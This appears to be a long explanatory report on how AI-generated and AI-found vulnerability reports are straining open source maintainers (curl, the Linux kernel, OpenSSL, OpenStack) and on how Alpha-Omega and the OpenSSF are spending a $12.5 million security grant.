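The maintainer who writes the newsletter Adventures in Nodeland uses an AI agent to help with triage and challenges its conclusions. This usually produces a long explanation of why the report is wrong, which goes back to "the AI on the other side". Less often, the exchange with the agent convinces him that the flaw is real. He used to accept reports he should have challenged, so he now demands much more evidence. This creates a risk that he will reject a real vulnerability, which Stenberg also mentions in his slides.

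Valsorda, a cryptographer who works on the Go programming language, thinks this risk has become smaller because language models now find many flaws so easily that someone else will soon report them again, and probably better. A project can therefore ban a person who sends slop without losing much. This seems right for easy flaws, as long as no attacker finds them before the second report arrives, but it does not apply to a subtle flaw that only one person has noticed.

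None of these accounts gives counts as detailed as curl's. Figures for the whole field are hard to collect because each open source project governs itself, according to a group writing for the Association for Computing Machinery, cited by Zorz (2026) in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*. Curl's numbers are therefore widely cited. Devansh, for instance, builds on Stenberg's 5% and 20% in *On AI Slop vs OSS Security*. Those figures cover half a year at one famous project that was paying for reports and probably attracted more careless senders than most.

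They are also weak evidence of what AI can do when someone checks its work, because the people sending slop to curl had mostly left the checking to Stenberg. Anthropic's 94% rests on a looser standard, but the gap between that figure and 5% is too wide for definitions to explain all of it.

### Why people send reports they have not checked

Devansh argues that a bounty hunter does better by sending a hundred unchecked reports than by verifying five. Curl's rewards averaged about $1,150 per confirmed vulnerability, so a report with a 5% chance of success was worth around $57 to its sender. A careless sender's chances were presumably worse than average, but even at 1% the report was worth more than $11. Producing it with a chatbot took perhaps a few minutes, while checking it properly could have taken hours.

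Ending a bounty does not discourage people who send reports for reasons other than money. A researcher whose finding receives a CVE number can publicly claim credit for it, which helps in a security career. Michael Winser of Alpha-Omega said on the OpenSSF podcast that people send reports for fame or validation, or just to do something cool, and leave maintainers with the work. Others sincerely want to help, but Stenberg thinks AI companies' marketing has misled many of them into trusting chatbots' answers about code.

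Senders who don't understand their own reports also slow down triage. Robinson told Axios that many of them now lack the basic knowledge to answer a maintainer's follow-up questions. The maintainer then has to investigate the report alone or, as in the WebSocket case, spend the day questioning what may be a chatbot.

Some false reports arise because a project has no written threat model, which states what a program is supposed to protect, from whom, and which users or inputs it trusts. CNCF gives the example of software that only an administrator with full control of the machine can run. If the program lets the administrator do something powerful, that is not a vulnerability, because the administrator could already do it. An AI tool given only the code may still report it as one, and without a written threat model the maintainer has to explain why it isn't each time.

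Even a careful report can give a maintainer more work and hardly any more security. Winser described an experienced researcher who used AI to find some flaws, sorted through them and reported them to a project. The maintainer agreed that they were real and did not want to throw them away, but an attacker would have had to combine perhaps dozens of them to achieve anything.

Winser considers the lack of published threat models a particular nuisance, and writing one is probably among the easier ways for a project to cut its triage time. But a threat model helps only if the sender or the sender's tool takes it into account. Curl documents its limits in unusual detail, yet its Mythos report still included documented behaviour.

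## How the problem moved from false reports to too many real ones

In 2025, false AI-generated reports were a fairly mild problem for the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who sits on the kernel's security team, wrote that the team was getting about one AI-hallucinated report a week, which he called "not bad overall" compared with other projects. The Linux news site LWN reprinted the remark in *Quote of the week* (2025).

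By March 2026 the complaint had shifted from false reports to the number of real ones. Willy Tarreau, another developer who handles the kernel's security reports, described the change in an LWN comment that Willison (2026) reposted. About two years earlier, the team had received two or three reports a week. That rose to perhaps ten a week over the following year, and the increase was all slop. Since the start of 2026 the team had been getting five to ten a day, most of them correct, and it had to bring in more maintainers. If each report took two hours, even five a day would take 70 hours a week to triage.

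Robinson of the OpenSSF told Poireault that maintainers now face an influx of relevant findings as well as slop. He dated the change to spring 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI followed with its own security programmes. Tarreau's numbers for the kernel suggest the change began somewhat earlier, since they had been climbing since January and Mythos Preview did not appear until April. Curl's reports improved in March, and Aisle's AI system found all twelve flaws fixed in OpenSSL's January release. Models that anyone could already use probably started the change, though Mythos Preview may have sped it up.

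### Real bugs, but mostly not vulnerabilities

A report can describe a real bug that is not a vulnerability. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, most bugs that people report through the security team are ordinary ones, which senders mistake for vulnerabilities because they don't know the kernel's threat model. A significant share of the reports concern bugs that developers have already fixed. Most reports to curl in spring 2026 still did not describe a vulnerability either, but Stenberg wrote that far more of them than before identified a real bug.

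The typical bad report used to describe a bug that did not exist, and now it often describes a real one that a maintainer would want to fix eventually. That is an improvement, but it does not make triage much quicker, because after confirming that the bug exists, the maintainer still has to work out whether an attacker could use it.

Some projects still reject nearly all the reports they receive. Ulises Gascon wrote for Alpha-Omega in late 2026 that Lodash, a widely used library of JavaScript functions, closes around 95% of its reports. Many of those include demonstration code that runs and does what the sender says, but the project doesn't consider the behavior a vulnerability.

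False alarms also still create a lot of work inside companies. The Linux Foundation's *State of AI Impact on Software Security and Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a study by Sam Boysel, found that AI coding tools sped up security development by 17%, while false positives from scanning tools increased workloads by 30%. Three in five teams shipped code faster than they could review it for security, and 82% of practitioners warned that relying too much on AI was weakening developers' security skills.

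These percentages appear to rest on practitioners' own estimates, which are less reliable than logged hours. The 30% figure also concerns scanning tools, so it does not measure how much time volunteer maintainers spend on reports from strangers. The OpenSSF was a partner in the study and helps manage the March grant, so it has some interest in results that show a need for security funding. Still, the study is a reason not to conclude from the kernel's experience that AI tools have stopped raising false alarms.

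### OpenSSL's inbox

OpenSSL's team said in August that it was receiving roughly 70 security reports and enquiries a month, up from around nine, according to Poireault. At four hours each, monthly triage would rise from 36 hours to 280, or seven weeks of full-time work for one person. At Robinson's range of two to eight hours per report, it would now take between 140 and 560 hours.

The time needed for repairs depends on how many reports are valid and how many of those are duplicates. Any number for OpenSSL is a guess, but the file-sharing software Samba offers a starting point for duplicates. In a debate on the public mailing list oss-security, Samba developer Douglas Bagnall estimated that people report "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs more than once. If people report each of those bugs exactly twice, three bugs produce four valid reports, so a quarter of the valid reports are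 duplicates.

The table shows the workload model's results for 70 messages a month, assuming four hours to triage each message, eight hours for each fix and Samba's rate of duplicates.

| Valid share | Distinct flaws | Triage hours | Repair hours | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6 | 280 | 21 | 301 |
| 15% | 7.9 | 280 | 63 | 343 |
| 50% | 26 | 280 | 210 | 490 |

Better reports therefore mean more work in total, because the team has more flaws to repair. But triage takes much less time per distinct flaw, falling from about 107 hours in the first row to 11 in the last.

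The triage hours are probably too high, because the model counts every message as a report, although some are enquiries that take minutes to answer. Good reports are also quicker to check. Tomáš Mráz, the OpenSSL Foundation's chief technology officer, praised the "high quality" of the reports behind the January release, in a statement that Aisle published. Repairs may take less time too, since Aisle says that half of its 20 findings in OpenSSL shipped with fixes it had written. But eight hours may be too little for a difficult fix in an encryption library, and the model leaves out the work of preparing a release.

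OpenSSL's releases give a rough check on the share of reports that are valid. The project fixed seven security issues in April, two to three months after its January release, which is about two or three a month. About 4% of messages led to a distinct published flaw if 70 a month were already arriving by then, or between a quarter and a third if the project was still getting nine a month, as it had before. The true share for those months is probably in between, and it may have been higher or lower for the reports that arrived in summer.

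### Why the CVE total rose

According to the count that Gascon cited for Alpha-Omega, the CVE catalogue gained 88,601 entries in 2026 through October 29, 125.3% more than in the same period of 2025. That implies about 39,300 entries in the earlier period.

The kernel accounts for part of the catalogue's growth. Each release used to fix around 500 vulnerabilities with CVE numbers. The count rose to roughly 1,200 for version 7.0 and nearly 2,000 for version 7.2, according to Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release*, which credits AI bug hunters with the increase. A new version comes out about every nine or ten weeks, so even 1,500 extra entries per release would explain well under a fifth of the catalogue's growth.

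Most of the kernel's new entries are also fairly minor. Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026) quotes the technology site Phoronix, which reported that many concern old or obscure drivers, the code that operates particular pieces of hardware. A typical computer uses only a small part of the kernel's code. Kroah-Hartman estimates that people who filter the CVEs by the files their own system uses will have to look at only about 10% of them.

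The number of CVE entries also depends on who assigns them and how readily. The kernel's developers give CVE numbers to a very wide range of fixes, and were already issuing thousands of them in 2024 and 2025. Marcus, who works at the Linux company SUSE, wrote in the *432 Linux kernel CVEs* thread that SUSE had automated much of its process to cope. A project that reserves CVE numbers for serious flaws would add far fewer entries for the same amount of repair work.

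On a smaller scale, the OpenJS Foundation's numbering body issued three CVE numbers in 2025 and almost 150 in 2026 up to the time of Gascon's post. It also kept adding projects over that period. Some of the flaws might otherwise have received a number from another organisation, or none at all, so the increase does not mean that discoveries rose fiftyfold.

Review delays can also distort the count. In July 2026 the kernel team published more than 400 CVEs on a single Sunday, which led Jan Schaumann to ask on oss-security how organisations were responding to the influx. Kroah-Hartman (2026) explained in *432 Linux kernel CVEs* that he had spent part of his weekend catching up on a review queue that had built up during six straight weeks of conferences and holidays. But he also wrote that the number of AI-found issues was still rising, and that it would take at least 18 months "to dig ourselves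 out of this mess".

AI may be adding flaws as well as finding them. If three in five teams ship code faster than they can review it, some of that code will contain vulnerabilities that later enter the catalogue. This can't explain the flaws that AI tools have found in decades-old code, but the catalogue's total combines those with flaws in new code.

### Several finders, one flaw

In his March comment, Tarreau also said that every day the kernel team was now seeing two people find the same bug with the same or slightly different tools, which it had never seen before. By early May the team had received up to three reports of one issue within two days, according to *Documentation: security-bugs* (Tarreau, 2026), a discussion of the kernel's reporting rules. On May 17 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because of the duplicates.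 Maintainers were spending their time on repeated reports and pointing people to fixes from weeks earlier, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*.

Unit 42 found that different models turn up different flaws, but many of the people sending reports to the kernel use the same few tools on the same code, so they often report the same flaws. They also can't see one another's reports on a private list, so they can't tell whether someone else has already reported the same flaw.

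Duplicate reports waste time and weaken the case for secrecy. An embargo, the agreed period of silence in coordinated disclosure, protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw. If two well-meaning people find it in the same week, an attacker with the same tool may have found it too. A project's count of duplicates leaves out attackers because they don't report what they find.

Aisle says it reported a memory error in OpenSSL, CVE-2026-28386, on January 6, and that Anthropic reported the same flaw on March 10, 63 days later. OpenSSL published the fix in April. Aisle is describing its own success, but it says OpenSSL's advisory credits both finders. Clemens Lang of Red Hat also reported that independent groups were finding the same flaws within the embargo period, but did not give a number. For the kernel, the gap between reports of the same flaw was often just the few days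 it takes to merge a fix, according to Kroah-Hartman's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), part of the oss-security debate.

Tarreau concluded in the same debate that "embargoes now play against security", because users remain exposed to anyone lucky enough to find the same problem. He thought an attacker could run a small model several times instead of using the best one. This is plausible, but duplicate reports are only indirect evidence for it. They prove that other people can find a flaw, but don't show how often attackers do.

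### The kernel's rule

On May 6 Torvalds proposed that any security bug found by AI should count as public. He argued that a bug found with more or less standard tools was by definition not secret, and that handling it in private only made it harder to fix. Tarreau considered this "only 99.9% true". He had used such tools and knew that luck and the user's effort mattered a great deal, so a researcher who had worked hard with a model might have found something that nobody else would. He wanted to allow for such cases, but admitted that most people reporting bugs wrongly believed theirs was one.

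Kroah-Hartman wrote that after "the past 2 months" of duplicates he would "violently agree" with Torvalds. He also argued that any finding becomes public because AI companies feed their models' output back into training. But independent discovery explains the duplicates better, since many arrive only a few days apart and training a new model takes far longer.

The kernel's documentation now tells people who find a bug with AI assistance that they "must treat it as public", even if they have reason to think otherwise. They should not publish a reproducer (the code or input that triggers the bug), but maintainers may ask for it privately. Tarreau noted that AI tools are good at writing reproducers, so withholding one may deter a casual attacker more than a capable one. The rule also depends on people admitting they used AI.

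The kernel's security team still accepts private reports of other serious flaws, and asks people who are unsure whether a bug qualifies to report it privately. Once a fix exists, the reporter or an affected company can ask the team to delay its release for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, to allow for testing and large-scale updates. The team releases fixes for bugs that are already public immediately.

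### The case for keeping reports private

The oss-security debate began on April 28, when Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for the cloud software OpenStack, wrote that he was "sorely tempted" to give up on embargoes for AI-found flaws. The next day, in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) wrote that OpenStack's processes were so overloaded that embargoes were being broken by accident before fixes were ready. He added that developers were already using public AI services to write those fixes, which might leak the details, and that many more people could help if reports were public.

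His colleagues replied that AI providers promise in some business contracts that one customer's information will not reach another, and that new data takes about six months to get into a public model, well beyond OpenStack's 90-day limit on embargoes. These are reasonable answers to the worry about leaks, but they don't address the possibility that two people will independently ask the same model about the same code. His colleagues also argued that AI services are slow and expensive, so saying that anyone could find a flaw with one is like saying that anyone could find it with enough time and money. This argument is less convincing given how little Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost.

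Stanley decided to keep reminding his colleagues to use embargoes only when necessary and to be careful with public AI services in the meantime. Others were moving further towards openness, and Alan Coopersmith of Oracle pointed to the developers of BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, three widely used programs for looking up internet addresses.

Bagnall's better objection to early publication is that AI also makes it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into a working attack, so it has become more important for everyone to patch at the same time. This argument for coordinating fixes holds even if several people already know about the flaw. An attacker who has found it privately endangers some users, but once a patch is public, every attacker can see where to look. The disclosure of one flaw, Copy Fail, left software vendors, projects and users scrambling, according to LWN's *LLM-driven security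 reports disrupt coordinated disclosure*.

Tarreau himself publishes fixes quickly but leaves unneeded details out of their descriptions. Yves-Alexis Perez objected that this also hides security fixes from the people who build other products on the code and need to know which changes are urgent. Kroah-Hartman replied that those people would get a list to work from at the end of 2027, then about 18 months away, when a European Union law, the Cyber Resilience Act, would start requiring projects to report their security fixes.

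The most hostile response came from ROI AI, a company that had reported about a dozen issues to OpenStack and was writing from its sales address. It said that people were exaggerating the problem and that Stanley had not yet called any of its reports invalid or duplicates. After OpenStack made one of ROI AI's serious reports public, the company said it would not have sent the report had it known that would happen. A dozen reports from one interested party are weak evidence of how common duplicates are, but the threat to stop reporting shows a drawback of the open approach. A project that publishes everything immediately may receive fewer reports from researchers who expect confidentiality.

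Bagnall suspected that the right answer depends on how people install updates. Some engineers at his company seem to spend all their time planning OpenStack upgrades, yet their workstations update curl automatically. If a project publishes a flaw and its fix together, the workstations may be safe within a day, while the cloud systems could stay exposed until the next planned upgrade.

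## How the money reaches projects and what it is meant to achieve

An overloaded security team mostly needs more hours from skilled people, and money can buy some of those hours. The March grant passes from the donors through the Linux Foundation to Alpha-Omega and the OpenSSF. Alpha-Omega awards its share as grants, usually to an organisation that then pays someone else to do the work. Some recipients are foundations that employ a security engineer for a programming language. Another is the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a nonprofit that arranges for outside specialists to audit a project's code. For example, Alpha-Omega funded an audit of vLLM, a program for running AI models, through OSTIF, and a security company called X41 D-Sec examined the code.

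Neither Alpha-Omega nor the OpenSSF has since published its share of the grant. The donors' statements suggest most of it went to Alpha-Omega. In the Linux Foundation announcement, Stormy Peters described AWS's $2.5 million as an investment in Alpha-Omega, and GitHub's Kyle Daigle mentioned only that programme. But AWS also wrote that both programmes would receive money. The two are also hard to separate, because Alpha-Omega is formally an "associated project" of the OpenSSF, which counts Alpha-Omega's grants among its own results.

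### Who chooses the recipients

The companies that pay for Alpha-Omega also help run it. Alpha-Omega (2024) described itself as a "Directed Fund" whose three continuing stakeholders were Google, AWS and Microsoft, and said it wanted to keep decision-making efficient. Alpha-Omega's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists a core team of four: one employee from each company and Michael Winser, a co-founder who used to work at Google. Until then, the team had made every significant decision unanimously.

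The leadership has since grown to seven. Alpha-Omega lists two people from Microsoft, two from AWS and one from Google, along with Winser and Mirko Swillus, who previously led the Sovereign Tech Fund, a German public fund for open source. Nobody on the list works for Anthropic or OpenAI, so neither company seems to have a direct vote on grants.

Engineers at large software companies are well placed to know which components matter, since their employers use so many of them. They are also choosing among projects their employers depend on, and outsiders can't easily check how they handle that. Alpha-Omega does not appear to publish minutes of its funding decisions or a list of rejected applications. It holds public meetings, but the OpenSSF's notes on them become very thin after January 2024. The February entry has four names and no topics, and the next one is from September 2025.

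Winser said on the OpenSSF podcast that Alpha-Omega has no full-time staff and that his own part-time role is his "retirement gig". The Linux Foundation provides a programme manager and a communications manager, though the communications manager was also on the OpenSSF's staff list for 2025. This keeps overheads low, and more than 91% of donations in 2024 went to grant recipients. Winser thinks Alpha-Omega could not handle the paperwork for a billion dollars if it kept working this way. The March grant is much smaller, but it is still a lot for a group whose members mostly have other jobs.

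### From $5 million to $20 million

Around the time the OpenSSF began in 2020, Microsoft and Google each put money into a Linux Foundation account without deciding how to spend it, according to Winser. The pandemic then took up everyone's attention. Michael Scovetta of Microsoft had written a paper called "Alpha Omega" about reducing open source risks, and he and Winser eventually began testing its ideas with $5 million.

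They launched the programme in February 2022. According to the OpenSSF launch announcement, "Alpha" would work directly with the maintainers of the most critical projects, while "Omega" would apply automated analysis to at least 10,000 widely used ones. Scovetta and Winser announced in their first annual report that AWS had joined with another $2.5 million.

The founders considered growing Alpha-Omega into a giant fund that paid for all open source security work, but decided against it. They wanted each grant to start a change that the recipient would keep up without them. By March 2026, the programme had made over 70 grants worth more than $20 million, according to the Linux Foundation.

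Alpha-Omega divides its grants into four categories. The table combines sums from its 2024 report, Alpha-Omega's March 2026 post and Alpha-Omega's *Grant Recipients*.

| Category | Grants in 2024 | Paid out in 2025 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security staff | $2,860,000 | Over $3.5 million | $580,000 to the OpenJS Foundation for JavaScript security (2025) |
| Package registries | $662,400 | $1.75 million | $192,400 to the security company Trail of Bits to improve how PyPI handles a project's deletion and status (2024) |
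| Audits and repairs | $626,500 | $1.25 million | $127,000 for an audit of OpenSSL (2023) |
| Experiments | $400,000 | No figure | Three months of work on protecting Jenkins, a tool for building software, from malicious scripts (2024) |

Most of the money pays for people, including engineers in residence, because Alpha-Omega has found that security improvements last longest when security is someone's job.

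Registries cost less to improve and reach far more users, since a new security feature can protect every package they carry. But they are expensive to run, and Winser pointed out that their costs rise with every download while donations stay flat. He estimated that each registry needs around $10 million a year to operate and meet Alpha-Omega's security goals, so the entire March grant would support one registry for fifteen months. He suggested that every company that has over $1 billion in revenue and makes meaningful use of registries should pay $10,000 a year, which he thought would raise about $100 million. Alpha-Omega pays for security work at the registries but not for their operating costs.

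The audits vary widely in depth. OpenSSL's $127,000 paid for eight weeks of one engineer's time, or about $16,000 a week. In 2025 Alpha-Omega spent $1.25 million on more than 60 audits, an average of at most $21,000 each, which would pay for a little over one week at OpenSSL's rate. The average is probably so low because some audits were very short. Alpha-Omega's *Quarterly Report Q3 2025* (2025) describes a programme of full audits for seven projects, including PyTorch and LLVM, and "rapid security reviews" for over 20 more. A rapid review is meant to take the reviewer and the project less than a couple of hours each.

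A longer audit can find flaws that a two-hour review would probably miss. FreeBSD, an open source operating system, received $137,500 in 2024 for a code audit and a review of its development process. The security company Synacktiv found critical flaws in bhyve, FreeBSD's software for running virtual machines. Some could let an attacker break out of a virtual machine into the host computer.

### Why the totals disagree

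Alpha-Omega wrote in March that it had paid out over $7 million in 2025. OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) puts the total at $5.8 million, invested in 14 critical projects, and the OpenSSF repeated that figure on the day of the grant announcement.

The $7 million and $5.8 million figures most likely differ because Alpha-Omega changed how it assigns grants to years. It used to count a grant in the year it paid out the money, but in its 2024 report it switched to the year in which the recipient uses the money. If the $7 million follows the old rule and the $5.8 million follows the new one, Alpha-Omega paid out at least $1.2 million in 2025 for work planned for other years. The figures for 2024 show a similar gap, with the OpenSSF reporting nearly $6 million in grants and Alpha-Omega's annual report giving $4,548,900.

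There may also be recipients beyond the 14 projects, or the OpenSSF may have stopped counting before the end of the year, as it did with course enrolments, which it counted only up to October. Neither organisation has explained the difference.

The running total of more than $20 million is harder to account for. Alpha-Omega put its grants up to the end of 2024 at nearly $8.6 million. Another $7 million or so in 2025 brings that to less than $16 million, so it would have had to award more than $4 million in the first eleven weeks of 2026 to pass $20 million by the March announcement. It may have done so, since new grants often start early in the year, but the total may also include donations that Alpha-Omega had not yet given out. On the podcast, Winser spoke of "over twenty million dollars in funding" and said the team counts "in big chunky ways".

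None of this suggests that money is missing, but it does make it hard to find a reliable baseline for measuring how much the March grant has added to Alpha-Omega's spending. In November 2026 Alpha-Omega still gave its annual budget as over $7 million, about what it paid out in 2025. Either that figure is out of date, or Alpha-Omega is spending the new money slowly, or some of the new money is replacing older donations.

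### Three aims for $12.5 million

Alpha-Omega said in its March post that its most immediate aim is to help critical projects use AI to find and fix exploitable flaws quickly, especially those that could affect a lot of other software. It wants to fit the tools into the way each project already works and to keep false positives low.

It also wants at least 10,000 critical projects to use advanced AI security tools before attackers can easily get the same capabilities. Finally, it wants at least 100,000 maintainers to know about such tools and learn to use them effectively through workshops, talks and free guidance.

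How long maintainers have to get ahead of attackers depends on when AI companies release their models, which Alpha-Omega doesn't control. Attackers could presumably already use the same tools as the people sending good reports to the Linux kernel, so early access can give maintainers a head start only with newer models.

### What Omega learned about 10,000 projects

The target of 10,000 projects goes back to the launch of Omega. In 2024 Alpha-Omega had the even more ambitious goal of making the top 10,000 open source projects free of critical vulnerabilities. It gave $220,000 to OpenRefactory, a company that scans code automatically, to look for flaws in the most downloaded packages on PyPI and work with maintainers to fix them.

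OpenRefactory analysed over 9,000 packages that year and reported 75 bugs, 30 of them high-severity. If the $220,000 covered all of this work, it cost about $24 a package. Alpha-Omega concluded that open source projects were "remarkably secure" and that most problems came from outdated dependencies (outside components a project relies on). That now looks too optimistic, because even if maintainers reject most of what Unit 42's AI system found in 2026, the remainder would far exceed the results of the 2024 scans.

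Alpha-Omega's other lesson from 2024 has held up better. Its report warned that adding money "isn't a quick fix". Alpha-Omega had hoped to get thousands of projects to adopt good security practices but admitted that it "did not get this done". Maintainers of smaller projects made clear that they did not want more work, and many were already giving up their nights and weekends.

A narrower experiment with Apache Airflow, a program for scheduling data-processing jobs, went better. Airflow relies on more than 700 other projects, and its maintainers chose 16 of them to approach first. Alpha-Omega saw the most progress where Airflow's team personally contacted the other maintainers, and some of those projects then adopted safer ways of publishing their packages. The results are encouraging, but this approach is slow, and the budget is too small to extend it to 10,000 projects.

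### What $1,250 can buy

Split evenly, the full $12.5 million would give $1,250 to each of the 10,000 projects Alpha-Omega is targeting, or $125 to each of 100,000 maintainers. At the roughly $400 an hour that OpenSSL's audit works out to, $1,250 would buy about three hours of a specialist's time and $125 about nineteen minutes. By Robinson's estimate, even three hours may not be enough to check one report properly.

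Alpha-Omega's usual grants are much larger, averaging $227,445 in 2024. At that size, the $12.5 million would fund about 55 grants.

Grants to foundations cover more projects per dollar. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts many Java projects, received $900,000 in 2024, and its security team handles vulnerabilities for over 400 projects. That comes to about $2,250 per project. Covering 10,000 projects at the same rate would take $22.5 million, nearly twice the March grant, and the salaries would be due again the next year.

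So Alpha-Omega can reach its targets only with methods that cost little more for 10,000 projects than for a hundred, such as registry features, shared tools, free guidance and access to AI models paid for by the models' developers. This approach has worked before. Trail of Bits used an earlier Alpha-Omega grant to give every package in the official index of Homebrew, a popular software installer for Macs, a signed record of how it was built.

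Fixing flaws is harder to scale. A registry can attach a record to a package automatically, but a fix changes the program itself, so someone who knows the code has to decide whether the change is right. AI tools may shorten that work, but they would have to shorten it a great deal for $1,250 per project to make a noticeable difference.

Winser plans to give maintainers AI tools that they control, along with instructions from security experts they trust. He argues that if maintainers find and fix the flaws in their own code first, strangers will have nothing left to report. He concedes that people will still have work to do. Maintainers would also need to run more than one search, because different models find different flaws.

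Asked what he hoped to see by the end of 2026, Winser called the targets of 10,000 projects and 100,000 maintainers "big hand wavy goals" and said he would be pretty happy with even 20% of them. That would be 2,000 projects or 20,000 maintainers, and the whole grant would come to $6,250 per project or $625 per maintainer. Alpha-Omega's March post gives no deadline, so the end of 2026 is better understood as Winser's hope than as a promise to the donors.

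### Applying for a grant

Alpha-Omega used to accept applications at any time, which made waiting times unpredictable and spread the money unevenly over the year. Later in 2026, it switched to four three-month rounds a year. Projects submit a short form in the first month. In the second, Alpha-Omega's staff and advisers help promising applicants write a full proposal and a description of the work. Alpha-Omega makes final decisions and payments in the third month. The last round of 2026 opened in October, with decisions due in December.

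OpenSSF's notes from December 2023 already describe the same three steps, and add that Alpha-Omega was "not yet at quarterly model". According to the notes, a good application has a clear effect on security, a definite timeline and work that can start soon. Research that might become useful years later is less likely to get money.

Alpha-Omega's *How to Apply* sets out the current rules. A project must use a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open source. Applicants must explain in their proposal why the project is critical, how secure it is now, what the grant should change and how they will measure that change. They should leave out details of flaws they have not yet fixed.

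The new calendar makes waiting times predictable, but they are still long. A maintainer who decides to ask for help on February 1 has just missed a round, and the next one opens in April and pays out in June. Winser said, speaking loosely, that AI coding tools now change every 18 days or so, which makes four or five months seem like a long time. A project whose inbox has suddenly filled up will usually need help from someone who already has funding.

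The process also favours organisations that can hire people. Alpha-Omega has said it looks for recipients mature enough to take on security work and prefers not to manage them. Its agreements contain few deadlines or fixed results, but recipients know that further money depends on meaningful progress. This arrangement is generous for a foundation with paid staff, but a volunteer who maintains a critical library alone may spend the time the grant was supposed to free on a proposal, monthly reports and monthly meetings.

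### What recipients report and how Alpha-Omega judges results

Each recipient has to publish a short report every month in Alpha-Omega's public GitHub repository. Under the new rules, it also attends monthly meetings with other recipients and writes three blog posts, at the beginning, middle and end of the grant.

The published reports describe the work in useful detail. According to Alpha-Omega's summary for the third quarter of 2025, for example, Node.js evaluated seven reports through HackerOne and fixed two high-severity vulnerabilities. Ruby Central, which runs the registry for the Ruby language, acknowledged that few people were taking part in its new security working group. But the summary gives no spending figures for individual recipients, so readers can't use it to work out what a given improvement cost.

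Winser said on the podcast that Alpha-Omega measures its impact "anecdotally". He considers this good enough for now, though not ideal, and warned that attempts to measure developers' productivity tend to go badly. He asks recipients to describe their effort each month and, over a longer period, its results. He thinks the reports at least prove that people are doing security work that nobody was doing before.

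That claim is reasonable but modest, because more work does not necessarily make software safer, and some improvements might have happened without a grant. Alpha-Omega's formal targets for 2025 have the same weakness. It wanted each recipient to meet at least 70% of its agreed objectives, and a third of the organisations it supported to find another source of security funding. Meeting both targets would not show whether attackers had fewer flaws to exploit.

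Alpha-Omega wrote that the March grant's success would depend on whether maintainers could reduce risk and fix serious vulnerabilities faster. These are better tests, but it has not published a starting figure for either, such as how long the projects it supports took to release a fix before March. Without one, it will be hard to show an improvement.

The OpenSSF's annual report lists "52 vulnerabilities fixed" among its headline numbers for 2025, and the OpenSSF used the same phrase when it announced its part in the March grant. But the body of the report describes these as "52 issues, findings, or hardening recommendations addressed". Hardening means making a program more difficult to attack, and a recommendation to do so need not involve an existing flaw, so the number of vulnerabilities among them could be well below 52.

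In an update on Alpha-Omega's site, OSTIF reported that projects had fixed over 100 findings from two years of jointly supported audits, including 11 of critical or high severity. The audits covered eight projects, so that is about one or two serious findings per project. This is a useful result for a traditional audit, but the number is small compared with the number of flaws AI tools now report.

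Timing makes it even harder to tell what the March money has achieved. By October 2026, Alpha-Omega's site featured a completed audit of Mbed TLS, an encryption library, and a new way to catch memory errors in eBPF, a system for running small programs inside the Linux kernel. Alpha-Omega had already listed both as new projects in its report for the third quarter of 2025, so neither can be a result of the March grant. If other grants take as long, much of what the new money pays for won't be visible until 2027. OSTIF wrote in a mid-2026 update for Alpha-Omega that the programme was mobilising to deal with the growing backlog of reported vulnerabilities, but gave no figure for how many had been resolved.

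### The OpenSSF's part

The OpenSSF, which promised in March to help maintainers with triage, has less experience than Alpha-Omega in giving out large sums. Its technical council awarded $663,248 to 14 of the OpenSSF's own initiatives in 2025, up from $100,000 for five proposals the year before. A tenth of the March grant would be nearly twice the 2025 total. The 2025 awards went to security audits, technical writers, a mentoring programme and similar work.

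Some of OpenSSF's activity since March does fit the promise. In its May newsletter, OpenSSF (2026) announced that it had formally accepted the Open Source Cyber Reasoning System, a project for finding and patching flaws automatically. The project grew out of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. One OpenSSF working group was also surveying open source developers about AI slop until the end of May, and another had released its first guide to writing secure Python code.

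The OpenSSF did not connect any of these to the $12.5 million, and at least two were planned or under way before the grant. It was already advising on the AI Cyber Challenge, and its 2025 report had scheduled the Python guide for early 2026. It does not appear to have published an account of what it has spent from the grant.

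## Security engineers placed inside open source communities

The most visible new work since March is a programme that pays security engineers in residence (SEIRs). An organisation that already serves an open source community, such as the Rust Foundation, hires each engineer with a grant from Alpha-Omega. The programme began in May 2026 with six-month engagements, and Alpha-Omega has since renewed it for six more months.

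Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* website lists 26 engineers in 11 ecosystems: Rust, PHP, JavaScript and Node.js, Ruby, Perl, Erlang and Elixir, Drupal, Eclipse, FreeBSD, the Linux kernel and OSTIF. OSTIF is actually a nonprofit that arranges audits, and its team helps projects in any ecosystem.

The job of security engineer in residence predates the 2026 engineers. Ruby Central, which runs the Ruby package registry, had earlier used Alpha-Omega money to keep Samuel Giddins in the post. The 2026 engineers differ mainly in using AI to search for flaws and in working as a group, with regular meetings and shared tools.

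The number 26 is a count of people, and many of them work part-time. Swillus's *Human Connections in a Sea of Automation* put the number at 30 in June, and Alpha-Omega has not explained the difference. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation lists three SEIRs but has the equivalent of 1.3 full-time staff for the work.

### Whether the March grant pays for it

The Rust Foundation's *An AI Security Engineer in Residence for the Rust Ecosystem* says that "part of the $12.5M" the Linux Foundation announced in March pays for the post. FreeBSD's link to the grant is nearly as clear. Kamdem, announcing the project for the FreeBSD Foundation, wrote that it falls under a Linux Foundation initiative and named the same seven donors.

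For the other communities, the link to the March funding is only implied. The PHP Foundation described that funding and then announced its own Alpha-Omega grant, without stating that the March money paid for it. The Eclipse Foundation did much the same. CPANSec's *Announcing the April Task Force* (2026) traces Perl's grant to a September 2025 open letter about the cost of running package registries and does not mention the March announcement. The announcements for Ruby, Node.js and Erlang credit only Alpha-Omega.

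The March grant probably pays for much of the programme, since the programme began within about two months of it. But Alpha-Omega has other income, including from the bank Citi, and has not published which donations support which engineers.

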